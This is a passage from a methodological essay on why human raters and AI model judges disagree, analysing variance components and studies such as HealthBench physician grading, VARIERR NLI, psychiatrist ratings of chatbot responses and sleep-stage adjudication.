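Many researchers know these components by the names that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein gave them in *Noise* (2021), a book about inconsistent judgments by doctors, judges and other professionals. Level noise is the variation in how strict or lenient people are on average, so it corresponds to the rater component. Pattern noise is variation in how they respond to particular cases. It has a stable part, which is the item-by-rater interaction, and a passing part, which is occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for radiation oncologists, gives the book's equation:

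system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In the example, level noise squared is 0.5 and pattern noise squared is 2, so system noise is √2.5, or about 1.6 points on the ten-point scale. The equation excludes differences between the answers themselves because they are not noise.

Pattern noise is easy to confuse with occasion noise. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, define the terms correctly in a table, but elsewhere they equate pattern noise with inconsistency in one doctor's decisions over time, which is only occasion noise. If Rater A gives the drug answer an 8 every week while the others give it a 4 and a 3, Rater A is consistent over time but still contributes a lot of pattern noise.

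Calling disagreement "noise" also implies a diagnosis, because the book reserves the word for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. That is reasonable for two criminal sentences for the same offense, but less obviously right for ratings of a contested construct. *Why do reviewers disagree?* analyzes 134,000 reviews of grant applications to four funders and finds that disagreement comes mainly from how particular reviewers respond to particular applications, and little of it from reviewers who are generally harsh or generous. It describes some of this disagreement as useful, since reviewers bring different expertise. A funder that tried to eliminate all pattern noise would lose the useful disagreement too.

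### What each part suggests about the cause

A large rater component is usually a reason to work on the raters. Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, recommend retraining when the people labeling a text differ systematically. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, suggests recalibrating or removing a model judge whose average score is far from the others'. But competent raters will also differ in their averages if the rubric uses a scale from 0 to 10 without describing what a 5 looks like. In that case, a few sample answers with agreed scores would help more than new raters.

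A small rater component does not show that the raters are good, because equally poor raters do not differ in level. In the earlier table of 100 harmfulness labels, both raters marked 50 answers as harmful, so the rater component is zero. The items contribute 36% of the variance and the leftovers 64%. These shares are the same whether the raters are right 80% of the time, perfect on the answers that have a correct label, or guessing about the hard ones.

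Bayerl and Paul's example has this weakness. They reanalyzed a 1991 study of phonetic transcription, in which four teams wrote down the sounds of recorded speech in broad or fine detail. Team accounted for only 0.41% of the variance in agreement, compared with 34% for the level of detail and 26% for the consonant being transcribed. Agreement averaged 89% for broad transcriptions and 64% for fine ones. Bayerl and Paul conclude that the selection and training of the teams had succeeded and that the task caused the unreliability. The figures show that replacing one team with another would have changed little, but fine transcription may have been too difficult for all four teams, in which case people with more training could have agreed on it.

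A stable interaction can arise in at least three ways, although it looks more like a rival standard than the other parts of the variance do. Rater A may believe that an AI model should never discuss drug doses without a prescription, in which case the construct is contested. Rater A may instead be a former nurse who noticed a dangerous dose that Raters B and C missed, in which case they are deficient. Or Rater A may have misread the rubric and will misread it again next week, in which case Rater A is deficient. The +2 is the same in all three cases. Messing advises reviewing the specific cases when the interaction between items and judges is large, which is sensible because the component only shows where to look.

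Occasion noise is better evidence of rater deficiency. A rater who calls the same answer harmful on Monday and harmless on Thursday has not applied a consistent standard. But a careful rater may also waver when the rubric does not settle the case. Carelessness is the more likely cause when the noise is spread evenly over easy and difficult answers, while the rubric is worth checking when the noise occurs only on a recognizable type of answer.

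The item component can also mislead, because it includes any mistake the raters share. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated scores from three AI models for 120 emails in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Kishore gave all three models a bias toward long emails, which human raters did not share. Each additional standard deviation of length raised the models' scores by 0.23 points relative to the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 5. Because the models shared this bias, the analysis counted it as a real difference between emails, which made the models appear more reliable.

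Variance shares from different studies are often not comparable. Messing reports that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in an AI safety benchmark's average score, and the item-by-judge interaction for another 16.7%. Averaging over many items largely cancels out disagreements about single items, but it doesn't remove a judge's general strictness. In the small table of harmfulness scores, raters contribute 11% of the variance in a single score. If one rater scored 100 answers with the same variance components, the variance of the average would be 0.5 + 2/100 + 2/100 = 0.54, and the rater component would be 93% of it.

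The shares also depend on which raters are in the pool. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used about 350,000 model judgments to estimate how reliably a single model judge could rank AI systems on the benchmark MT-Bench if it scored an unlimited number of items. With the same items and rubric, the estimate was 0.600 for a pool of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.798 for the six current judges.

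### Which ratings a team needs

Many teams cannot estimate all four components because of the way they assigned the work:

| How the team collects ratings | What it can separate |
|---|---|
| Different raters for each answer, one rating each | Items from everything else |
| The same raters for every answer, one rating each | Items, raters, and a mixture of interaction and occasion noise |
| The same raters for every answer, two or more ratings each | All four components |

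The first arrangement is a nested design and the other two are crossed. Crowdsourcing projects are often nearly nested, since each worker labels whatever items are available. If every rater labels only one item, it is hard to tell whether a rating reflects a strict rater or a harmful answer. Some overlap in the items that raters label is enough to estimate strictness, but getting direct evidence of whether raters would give an answer the same rating again requires having them rate it more than once.

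Repeating a rating is easy with model judges, but the repeats can make the judges look more consistent than they are. Anand ran every judgment three times because a single run cannot separate the highest-order interaction from random variation. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, because the service Anand used to access the models had stored the earlier responses and sent them again. A team that missed this would have concluded that its judges were almost perfectly consistent. Setting a model's temperature to zero has a similar effect. Messing points out that the model then always produces its most probable next word, even when an alternative was almost as likely. A judge that gives "harmful" a 51% probability would return that label every time, which would hide how close the decision was.

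Repeated runs of one model also cannot replace several raters. In Kishore's simulation, runs of the same model with the same prompt agreed very closely (typical Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93). When Kishore treated other models and equivalent wordings of the prompt as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single score was only 0.74. Run-to-run variation made up only 6.7% of the variance. Stable disagreements between models about particular emails made up 9.5%, and repeated runs of one model cannot reveal them.

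Even a good design may leave some components very uncertain. Kishore's estimate for differences in strictness between models was 0.077, but with only three models the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. The rater component of 0.5 in the harmfulness example is also unreliable because it comes from only three raters.

### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The cases come from the data on graders in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Each consists of a conversation, an AI model's response and one written criterion, which physicians mark as met or not met. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of judgments and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

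We can first correct these figures for chance agreement. If two physicians each marked 77% of cases as met at random, they would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of them. The physicians actually agreed on 77.5%, so kappa is about (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36 if we treat every case as having two graders. Raw agreement is much higher than in the harmfulness table, but agreement beyond chance is about the same.

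Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance of the labels into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician component is level noise, and it is small. Seven physicians had unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few bad graders are not the main problem. However, yes-or-no labels hide some differences in strictness. A strict physician and a lenient one will agree on excellent and terrible responses and differ only on borderline ones, so part of the difference between them ends up in the residual.

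The criterion component reflects that some of the 34 criteria were harder to meet than others, which is not disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore analyzed disagreement separately and found that the criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of its variation, depending on the method. They also tried medical specialty, the benchmark's own categories, response length and numerical representations of the text's meaning, but none of these predicted disagreement well.

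Their most useful result concerns missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible (missing context or ambiguous phrasing) | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only irreducible (medicine has no clear answer) | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when a fuller or clearer conversation could have resolved the uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference. A separate set of tags gave a similar result for missing context alone, where the disagreement rate was 35.3% with insufficient context and 25.8% with sufficient context.

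This comparison is observational, so the groups may differ in other ways. For example, conversations that lack information may have been graded on different criteria, such as whether the response asked the user for more details, and physicians might disagree more about those. Still, this is fairly strong evidence that missing information lowers agreement in HealthBench, and a benchmark designer can address that without changing the raters or the rubric.

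### Is the ceiling "largely structural"?

Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis doesn't establish their claims about rater agreement in medical AI evaluation. They conclude that the agreement ceiling is "largely structural" and that better rubrics alone will not raise it. If they are right, hiring better graders would be mostly a waste of money. They also suggest that the mediocre score of HealthBench's model grader mainly reflects how often physicians disagree.

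The 81.8% residual includes both disagreement among physicians and differences between cases, because the statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If every physician agrees that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the two responses still goes into the residual. We can roughly estimate the size of each part. With two graders per case, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or 0.225 / 2 = 0.1125. Subtracting the physician component leaves about 0.108, which is 60% of the total variance. The rest of the residual, about 0.040 or 22% of the total, consists of differences between cases on which physicians agree. A term for the case would have separated the two parts, since every case had at least two graders.

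The same confusion arises when Borgohain and Mariathas contrast their 2.4%, the share of variance that comes from differences between physicians, with another study's intraclass correlation of 0.43, which measures how much clinicians agree. They suggest that yes-or-no grading may have limited the variance they could observe. The comparable HealthBench figure is the kappa of about 0.36, which is only slightly below 0.43.

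The remaining 60% combines stable differences between physicians over particular cases with occasion noise, and the data can't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this. Based on a study in which pathologists reread the same biopsies, they suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of their residual. They call this noise irreducible, but a benchmark could reduce it by averaging repeated grades or by giving tired physicians fewer cases. If their estimate is roughly right, a good part of the disagreement comes from rater deficiency.

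The finding that hardly anything predicts disagreement is also weak support for a structural ceiling. Unpredictable disagreement fits occasion noise at least as well, because an ambiguous criterion or a borderline response should leave some trace in the text, whereas a momentary lapse would not. Another explanation is that the outcome the models had to predict was partly luck. Exactly two graders rated 94.1% of cases, and two graders will agree half the time even on a case that divides physicians evenly.

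The small share for criteria means that the 34 criteria produced similar amounts of disagreement. This would also happen if most of them were equally vague, so the rubric could still be a source of disagreement. Three AI models classified the wording of the criteria, and by majority vote about 70% of the criteria were normative, meaning that they called for a value judgment. More normative wording was associated with slightly more disagreement, but the models agreed only moderately on which wording was normative. Testing whether clearer criteria would help would require rewriting them and having physicians grade the same responses again.

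The result for medical uncertainty doesn't settle the matter either, because an uncertain medical question can have a clear rubric. If nobody knows whether a supplement prevents migraines, physicians can still easily grade whether a response says the evidence is inconclusive. They may well disagree about whether advice on a cut finger is "appropriately reassuring", though the medicine is simple. The similar rates of 13.4% and 13.2% are evidence that unsettled medicine does not cause much of the disagreement, but they provide little evidence about construct ambiguity, which depends on the criterion.

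Borgohain and Mariathas understate their best result. They infer that most of the ceiling would remain if the information gaps were closed, because the uncertainty categories explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. But that figure measures how well the categories predict whether physicians will disagree on a single case, not how many disagreements would disappear. The disagreement rate across the 8,526 cases was about 19.2%. If the rate had been no higher for cases with reducible uncertainty than for the others, the overall rate would have been about 13.3%, or roughly three in ten fewer disagreements. This estimate assumes that the reducible uncertainty causes the extra disagreement.

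Borgohain and Mariathas's top priority for future work is to have the same physicians grade the same cases twice, which would show how much of the 60% is occasion noise. To learn whether the stable remainder comes from rival standards, different medical knowledge or a consistent misreading of the criteria, the physicians would also have to explain their grades.

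## Asking raters to judge again and to give reasons

If a team can go back to its raters, it can ask them to judge the same items again and to explain why they chose each label. Neither step requires ground truth. A rater who changes a label the second time probably made a mistake the first time. If the rater keeps the label and gives a reason that other raters accept, the item probably has more than one valid answer.

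Suppose Rater A marks an answer about drug doses as harmful because it doesn't ask for the patient's weight. A month later, Rater A may notice that the answer does ask, in its last line, and withdraw the label. That was a slip. But if the answer really doesn't ask, and the raters who marked it harmless agree that this is a fair objection, the rubric seems to allow both labels. There are four possible outcomes:

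| | Other raters accept the reason | Other raters reject the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rater keeps the label | Probably a second valid answer | A private standard, or a mistake the rater can't see |
| Rater withdraws the label | A defensible answer that the rater no longer prefers, or one the rater gave up under pressure | Probably a slip |

### Judging the same item twice

Repetition alone is the simplest version. Forty-nine US pathologists each read the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart, which is long enough to forget most of them. They agreed with their own first reading only slightly more often than they agreed with each other:

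| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement between pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still inside the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

If the pathologists were interchangeable, each would agree with a colleague as often as with themselves, so the gap between the columns reflects stable differences between them. For atypia, pathologists contradicted themselves 47% of the time and each other 57% of the time, so roughly four-fifths of the disagreement would remain even if they all had the same standards. For the other three diagnoses, the share is between 70% and 76%. Under Borgohain and Mariathas's assumption, occasion noise accounts for a quarter to a half of the disagreement between physicians in HealthBench. That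 looks low compared with the pathologists' shares, if grading chatbot responses is similar to reading slides.

Pathologists changed their own diagnoses of atypia so often that different standards cannot be the main reason they disagree with each other. General carelessness is also unlikely, because the same pathologists were very consistent about invasive cancer. Atypia lies between benign tissue and carcinoma in situ, so a repeat diagnosis can shift in either direction. The pathologists may lack the skill to classify these slides, or the criteria may leave the boundaries vague, and asking them to judge the slides again can't show which.

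Pathologists repeat other readings much more consistently. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports on a worldwide course that taught 751 pathologists to estimate what percentage of a tumor's cells carry PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. In 4,441 pairs of readings, a pathologist who read a sample twice put it on the same side of the 1% cut-off 95.9% of the time and on the same side of the 50% cut-off 91.4% of the time. Fresh training and a numerical cut-off probably helped. But repeating ratings too soon partly tests the raters' memory, and these pathologists had only 15 samples to remember from one day to the next.

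A rater who repeats a label, even after a long gap, could be applying a rival standard or still misreading the rubric. The rater's reason for the label might show which.

### A label, a reason and a second look

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a four-step procedure that asked raters both to judge again and to give reasons. The task was natural language inference, in which raters read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The 500 items came from a collection on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the researchers expected low agreement.

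1. Four raters, who were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, labeled every item. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation.
2. At least a month later, the same four people received all the pairs without names, including their own. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgments.
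3. The researchers counted a pair as self-validated if its own writer said yes, and as peer-validated if at least two of the other three raters did.
4. They called a label an error if none of the raters who had chosen it stood by their explanation.

In one item, the first sentence puts the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents each. The second reads: "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." The raters gave all three labels:

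| Label | Reason | Writer's later verdict | Other raters who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | It is $5 for a piece of newspaper | Withdrew | None of 3 |
| Neutral (two raters) | The text gives the lowest price, not the highest | Both kept | All 3 |
| Contradiction | The text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Withdrew | 2 of 3 |

The entailment label looks like a slip, perhaps by someone who read cents as dollars. Contradiction is harder to classify, because a price "as low as" 5 cents doesn't strictly rule out $5, though few people would expect it. The rater who chose contradiction dropped that label after seeing the case for neutral, while two others found it sensible. The label is therefore an error under the rule in the fourth step but a valid second answer according to the other raters' vote. The construct seems underdefined here, because one more line in the instructions could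 tell raters whether to judge by strict logic or ordinary expectations.

Across all 500 items, agreement rose sharply as the researchers removed the labels that failed each test:

| Labels included | Pairs left | Labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Self-validated only | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Peer-validated only | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Both rater error and ambiguity in the construct contributed to the disagreement. The raters withdrew 11% of their own explanations, so some of the original disagreement came from their mistakes. But assuming every item has at least one valid label, roughly two-thirds of the extra labels remained after the self-review, and more than a third remained after the peer review.

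However, the rise in alpha exaggerates how much of the disagreement was error, because removing rejected labels raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. Suppose three raters label an item neutral and a fourth labels it contradiction, and nobody has made a mistake. If two of the first three reject the contradiction label because they read the sentence differently, peer validation deletes it. The deletion raises agreement from three of six pairs of raters to three of three. The 0.69 therefore doesn't estimate the agreement ceiling. Self-validation is less circular, since nobody can delete another person's label, but the raters could see everyone's explanations when they reviewed their own. Having them relabel the items from scratch would have given a less biased figure.

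The labels that raters withdrew from their own answers overlapped only partly with those their peers rejected. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the other raters' judgments supported them. Raters had withdrawn 47 of the 100 labels with the least support, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. When the labels were ranked by how few of the four raters had chosen them, the lowest 100 included 42 withdrawn labels, so judging the explanations added little to counting votes. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowdworkers identified only 35.

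Neutral labels caused the most trouble. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that failed at least one of the two tests, the other raters rejected 92 that their writers still accepted. We would expect this if raters have their own standards for how much doubt makes a statement neutral, though some of the 92 may be mistakes that their writers missed twice.

### One shared truth or one for each rater?

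*From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses these data to ask whether the raters were all aiming at the same answer. Its framework starts from one true label per item and, much like generalizability theory, divides error among items, raters and momentary lapses. It then allows each rater a personal truth, the shared interpretation of the item plus that rater's lasting departure from it. A rater can make mistakes by either standard. For example, a rater who regularly misses sarcasm, despite thinking it offensive, is wrong by their own standard.

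To choose between the two kinds of truth, the paper models the chance that a reviewer accepts an explanation:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + writer + reviewer + item + writer–reviewer pair

If there is one shared truth, the same items should confuse everybody, so the variance between items should be much larger than the other variances. If each rater has a personal truth, raters who think alike will accept each other's explanations, so the variances for writers and for pairs should be much larger than the variance between items.

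An average reviewer accepts about 91% of explanations for an average item. The last column shows how far the rate falls when one of the four terms is a standard deviation below average:

| Source | Variance | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 | 76% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78% |
| Writer–reviewer pair | 0.23 | 86% |
| Writer | 0.02 | 89% |

The paper concludes that personal truths describe the task better, but its own rule does not support this, because the variances for writers and pairs add up to 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance. The data don't fit the pattern for a shared truth either, because reviewers differ even more than items do. But the reviewer term measures general strictness, and reviewers can differ in strictness while sharing the same truth.

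Only the pair term bears directly on whether some raters share an interpretation that others lack. It may be inflated, because in 4 of the 16 pairs a rater reviews their own explanations. If raters tend to approve their own work, that would create variance between pairs even if everyone interpreted the items the same way. All the estimates of differences between people also come from just four raters.

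The paper's other evidence is no more decisive. Raters differed greatly in how often they disagreed with their own labels (a variance of 1.41, compared with almost zero for items), which the paper takes as a sign that stable rater tendencies cause the disagreement. But this variance measures how much the raters differed in self-criticism, and they could differ in that and still agree about every item.

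Under a shared truth, ambiguity is associated with a ninefold increase in the odds of error. This follows largely from the definitions, because an item counts as ambiguous if raters accepted more than one label for it, and a label counts as an error if it differs from the consensus. The two "trials" used to estimate momentary lapses are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which takes the explanation into account, rather than repeated labeling.

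The paper acknowledges that raters who consistently side with each other may only have learned the same shortcut or had the same training. The test would be more informative with more raters and no self-reviews. Researchers could then read each camp's explanations to see whether its members share a defensible standard or a misreading.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, draw a bolder conclusion from raters' reasons. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected four AI models' responses to each. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 responses on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm, using 5-point scales with a written description of every level. Beforehand, the psychiatrists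 spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

Agreement was still poor. The single-rater intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295:

| Factor | Psychiatrist A, mean | Psychiatrist B, mean | Psychiatrist C, mean | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
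| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The ratings also differed more on responses about suicidal thoughts (an average distance of 0.60 points from the mean rating) than on those about ADHD (0.46 points).

Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2 on boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A rated 4. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a fixed gap in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rater's scores would depend on the responses.

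After the psychiatrists finished rating, the researchers interviewed each for 45 to 60 minutes. A's first concern was whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the user to seek help, and C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. The interviews also explained the ratings for boundaries. C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

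Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is "not measurement error that better calibration could resolve". They argue that the psychiatrists had already gone through careful calibration, that each was applying a coherent clinical philosophy, and that further discussion could only make one of them abandon theirs. If this is right, the construct is contested, and averaging the three scores produces a number that none of the psychiatrists would defend.

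### Could better calibration have helped?

The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists had different priorities, but they don't show that calibration would fail. Nobody rated a response twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement is occasion noise. According to the paper's own list of limitations, further calibration might address some of the differences in framework.

The dispute about boundaries looks like a gap in the rubric. The rubric's description of a 2 lists "No disclaimer" first, then overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that has no disclaimer but sensibly refers the user to a doctor meets half of each description. C went by the missing disclaimer and A by the referral. One more sentence in the rubric could have resolved this, for example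 that a response without an explicit disclaimer can't score above 2. On a strict reading, the existing text already supports C, since a 4 requires the role statement.

We can't tell whether the construct is contested, because nobody offered the two psychiatrists, A and C, a scoring rule to accept or reject. They may well disagree about how much a disclaimer matters, but they might have accepted separate scores for the disclaimer and the referral. Whoever uses the scores could then decide how to weigh the two.

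Jafari and colleagues also make a mistake in their account of C's philosophy. They describe C as consistently the most demanding because C gave the highest scores for harm and the lowest for empathy and boundaries. But in their rubric a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm", so C rated the responses as less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, unless C used the scale backwards. The high averages also suggest a ceiling effect on the harm scales.

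Some of the psychiatrists' comments suggest that missing information, rather than rival values, caused some of the disagreement. B explained that raters have to picture the person receiving the response and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do". Giving raters a short description of the user would remove that source of disagreement without requiring anyone to change their clinical philosophy.

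### Letting experts answer each other

In adjudication, raters who disagree see each other's labels and reasons and then decide again. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues tried adjudication with 36 sleep experts, most of them registered technologists. Panels of three assigned each 30-second window of 12 patients' recordings to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or REM sleep. The experts first worked alone and disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%).

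They then took turns reviewing the disputed windows. Each expert saw the panel's votes and any reasons from earlier turns under pseudonyms, then chose a stage again and cited at least one of 36 rules from the official guidelines. After one turn each, 1,667 of the disputes (37%) remained, and the share of windows with a unanimous label had risen from 56% to 84%.

There was no control group whose members reviewed their labels without seeing anyone else's. Some experts would have changed their minds on a second look anyway, and others may have given in to the majority. Giving each expert a second turn might also have settled some of the remaining disputes. We therefore can't conclude that 63% of the disputes came from rater deficiency and 37% from ambiguity.

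The discussion also lowered the share of sleep that the experts classified as REM, with changes for individual patients ranging from −7.5 to +1.4 percentage points. Random slips would tend to cancel out, so the experts either corrected a common bias or adopted one, and we can't tell which without ground truth.

The cited rules are the best evidence of why disputes persisted. A split over whether slow brain waves were relevant multiplied the odds of deadlock by about 167, while a difference in the experts' experience multiplied them by only 1.8. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that disputes over specific features of the data explain deadlock best. This conclusion is partly circular, because experts who still choose different stages have to cite different rules, which mention different features. A team can still use these features as a list of things to examine. A dispute over slow waves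 may mean that one expert overlooked them or that the guidelines are unclear about what counts as a slow wave.

Some of the disagreement came from experts viewing the same night's recording with different display settings, not from differences in skill or definitions. In an early trial, experts sometimes agreed as soon as they adjusted the display. In the main study, panels whose members had different signal filters switched on were more likely to disagree and less likely to resolve their disputes.

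### Rationalization and conformity

People don't always know why they made a judgment, and they can easily invent a plausible reason afterwards. For this reason, Weber-Genzel and colleagues criticize explanations collected after labeling, and had their raters write each explanation along with the label. That prevents raters from forgetting their reasons, but not from choosing a label on instinct and then finding an argument for it. A convincing argument also doesn't show that the label is right. In the newspaper item, two raters accepted the argument for contradiction, although the person who had made that argument no longer did.

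A stated reason is more credible if it predicts ratings. If C followed the rule about disclaimers, most of the 28 responses that did not receive a 2 for boundaries should explicitly remind the user that they are talking to an AI. Anyone with the responses and ratings could check this in an afternoon. If such reminders were just as common among the other 332 responses, C's explanation would be a rationalization, even if C sincerely believes it. This kind of check would be much stronger if experts described their clinical framework before they started rating, as Jafari and colleagues recommend.

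Conformity is a bigger problem for adjudication than for private explanations. When Schaekermann and colleagues first had experts meet in person, the group sometimes favored whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert. Some of this persisted over video, so the final system used written reasons and hid the experts' identities. But it still displayed the votes, and an expert who sees that two colleagues disagree may switch without being persuaded.

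Jafari and colleagues raise the same worry about long calibration sessions, which they say could end up measuring group conformity. This is a fair objection to treating agreement after a discussion as proof that the construct is clear, but a weak reason to skip the discussion. A team can keep the original labels, have some raters review their own work without seeing anyone else's, and give the panel new items to rate separately after the discussion. Agreement on the new items should rise if the raters now share a rule, but it will stay the same if they only gave in to each other.

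## Letting raters mark more than one answer

A rater can think that two labels are equally defensible, but most rating tasks accept only one. Suppose two raters read a piece of political satire by an AI model, and each thinks it could reasonably be labeled "harmful" or "not harmful". If they pick different labels, the agreement coefficient counts a disagreement even though they hold the same view. Agreement can also mislead, because a rater who is sure that the satire is harmful may match a colleague who picked "harmful" but would have accepted either label.

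Raters can reveal such doubts afterwards by giving reasons or discussing the items. It is simpler to ask them, while they look at each item, to mark every label they find reasonable.

### Two ways of asking

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the information lost in forced-choice elicitation, where a rater selects only one option. In response-set elicitation, the rater selects every option that could reasonably apply. A yes-or-no question has two options but three possible response sets: yes alone, no alone, and both.

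A task is underspecified, in their terms, if it has more possible response sets than options. The designer of a yes-or-no task can fix this by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both other answers are reasonable. The task is then fully specified. Its rubric may still be unclear, but raters now have a way to report that.

When a rater marks two labels, the response set does not show why both seem reasonable. An earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024), calls an item ambiguous if it gives too little information to settle on one interpretation, and vague if it is unclear where to draw the line. Vagueness in this sense comes from an underdefined construct.

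### How opinions become votes

The preprint of the 2025 paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), contains a mathematical model of how raters get from an opinion to a vote:

1. A rater's stable response set contains the labels that the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. The response-set distribution, θ*, is the share of raters who hold each possible set.
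2. Raters sometimes overlook a label or mark one by mistake. The error matrix, E, gives the probability that a rater with a particular stable set will mark each possible set. Multiplying E by θ* gives the sets that raters actually mark.
3. The forced-choice matrix, F, gives the probability that a rater who would mark a particular set will choose each label when only one is allowed. If the set contains one label, the rater chooses it. If it contains two, F describes how raters resolve the doubt.

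The forced-choice votes, O, are therefore:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here are three invented groups of raters who judge the same answer. Anyone who accepts both labels flips a coin when forced to choose.

| | Two camps | Both labels fit | Careless readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable set: only "harmful" | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Stable set: only "not harmful" | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Stable set: both | 0% | 60% | 0% |
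| Errors | None | None | 40% miss a dangerous line and mark only "not harmful" |
| Sets they mark (harmful / not harmful / both) | 60 / 40 / 0 | 30 / 10 / 60 | 60 / 40 / 0 |
| Forced-choice votes (harmful / not harmful) | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

In the group for whom both labels fit, 30% of raters accept only "harmful" and 60% accept both labels. Half of those who accept both choose "harmful", so it gets 60% of the votes. The vote split is the same in all three groups, and two raters drawn at random from any one group will agree 52% of the time. But when two raters from the group for whom both labels fit disagree, there is a seven-in-eight chance that at least one label is acceptable to both.

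The preprint proves that, even when raters make no errors, single choices can reveal θ* only if the task is fully specified. In this example, the columns of F are (1, 0) for raters who accept only "harmful", (0, 1) for those who accept only "not harmful" and (0.5, 0.5) for those who accept both. The last column is the average of the other two, so raters who accept both labels affect the votes exactly as a group split evenly between the other two types would. Even a team that knew about the coin flips could not tell whether a 60–40 vote came from a group in which nobody accepted both labels or one in which 80% did.

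If raters mark response sets instead, the middle group is easy to recognize because 60% of its members mark both labels. The two camps and the careless readers still look identical. Response sets can therefore show that raters see more than one defensible answer, but not whether a disagreement comes from a different standard or a mistake.

### The same rates for every rater

The model assumes that raters with the same stable set have the same probability of making each error on a given item, and that raters who would mark the same set have the same probability of choosing each label. The first assumption excludes a careless rater on an otherwise careful team. The second excludes a team in which one rater always chooses "harmful" when in doubt and another always gives the AI model the benefit of the doubt. An analysis of variance would show these two raters as differing in strictness, even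 if their response sets were identical.

The equation still holds for a mixed group if E and F are averages over its members, but those averages may not apply to other raters. Suppose that when raters in a large group accept both labels, half of them always choose "harmful" and the other half always choose "not harmful", so the average rate of choosing "harmful" is 50%. A panel of three raters from the first half would vote unanimously for "harmful" on an answer even if all three accepted both labels.

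E also counts only lapses as error, not ignorance, because a stable set is what a rater endorses when working carefully. θ* therefore describes competent opinion only if the raters are competent. For example, a rater who doesn't know that a dose is dangerous will carefully and consistently mark "not harmful", and the model will count this as a difference in interpretation rather than an error.

### Choosing a model judge

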